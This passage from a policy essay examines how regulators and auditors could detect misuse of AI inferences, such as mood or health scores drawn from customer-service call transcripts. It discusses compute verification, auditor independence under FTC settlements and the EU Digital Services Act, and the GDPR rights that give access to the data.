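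Closing that gap would mean accounting for everything the computers do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposes tapping the network connections of data centres and checking random samples of committed records. The evidence could be used to identify each run of a model and allow only approved models and uses. Such monitoring might be worth its cost for a few very large data centres, but it seems out of proportion for a phone company, which could also avoid it by copying a recording to a laptop outside the monitored network.

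### An inference nobody acts on

Suppose a team leader at the operator copies one transcript to her laptop, asks a model there whether the caller seems depressed, reads the answer and closes the program. The caller still gets the normal refund, so a test from outside finds nothing. The model did not train on the transcript, and the proofs for the official summary remain valid. Inspectors would find the request only if the laptop kept a record and they had a reason to examine it. The best chance of detecting the misuse is probably a report from a colleague who saw the screen.

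An inference can matter even if nobody has acted on it. The estimate is already health data under the GDPR, and the team leader may remember it when the customer rings again. A company could also keep a million such scores unused until it changes its business plan. Outside tests would detect nothing until then, too late to stop the company from compiling the scores.

Organised misuse is easier to detect. An operator that scores every caller needs software, storage and staff, all of which inspectors can find. If the scores affect refunds, a few hundred test calls may reveal the pattern. Small, informal or dormant cases remain the hardest to detect, and they take little effort with general-purpose models.

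### Who pays, and who may demand access

Iqbal and colleagues had funding from public research grants and the Innovation Lab of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. Because they worked independently of Amazon, they could see only what left the speaker and what came back as advertising. They suggest adding a debugging interface to the device so that developers and auditors could observe data sharing directly.

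Auditors hired by the provider see more, but they depend on it for their next contract. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to pay an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively. The period it assessed included December 2015, when Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users. PwC may simply have checked the procedures that Facebook described, so this does not show that it was biased, but an auditor that didn't depend on Facebook for work would have had less reason to stop there.

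The EU's Digital Services Act tries to reduce the conflict of interest. Very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not sell them related services in the year before or after, may not take a fee that depends on the result, and must be replaced after ten years. The platform still chooses the firm. Funding audits through a levy and having a regulator choose the firm would remove the platform's control over who audits it, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

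The right to demand access depends on who is asking. Regulators have it under the GDPR, and Article 28 requires an AI company that processes calls on the operator's behalf to let the operator audit it. In American lawsuits, including those over voiceprints, plaintiffs can demand internal documents once the case reaches discovery. Approved researchers can request data from very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, but only to study certain broad risks. The caller can ask for the data the operator holds about her, which may include a score if the operator admits to having one. Neither she nor a consumer group acting on its own initiative can inspect the operator's systems.

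The case for making access mandatory is strong, because companies with something to hide are the least likely to volunteer it. A provider that chooses which system, month or log an auditor sees can pass an audit without complying. Compulsory access would also let auditors look for secondary inferences that no outsider could detect.

Audits face serious objections. An auditor who listens to complaint calls uses them for a purpose the callers did not expect. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests to a model affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring how a developer trained it. Auditors also need records to inspect, so requiring companies to be auditable encourages them to keep data they should delete. Trade secrets could leak, and a small firm may not be able to afford the audits that a phone company can.

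Most of these objections concern what auditors see, not whether they should have access. An auditor checking for mood or health estimates can start with the instructions that staff gave the model, the programs that ran and the places where results went. She seldom needs the recordings. Mandatory inspection by someone the operator did not choose seems justified for a large operator that keeps a log of such instructions. Staff can type a customer's details into an instruction, so the log needs its own access limits and deletion date. The log would also have to cover every model that staff could give a transcript to, including models on their laptops.
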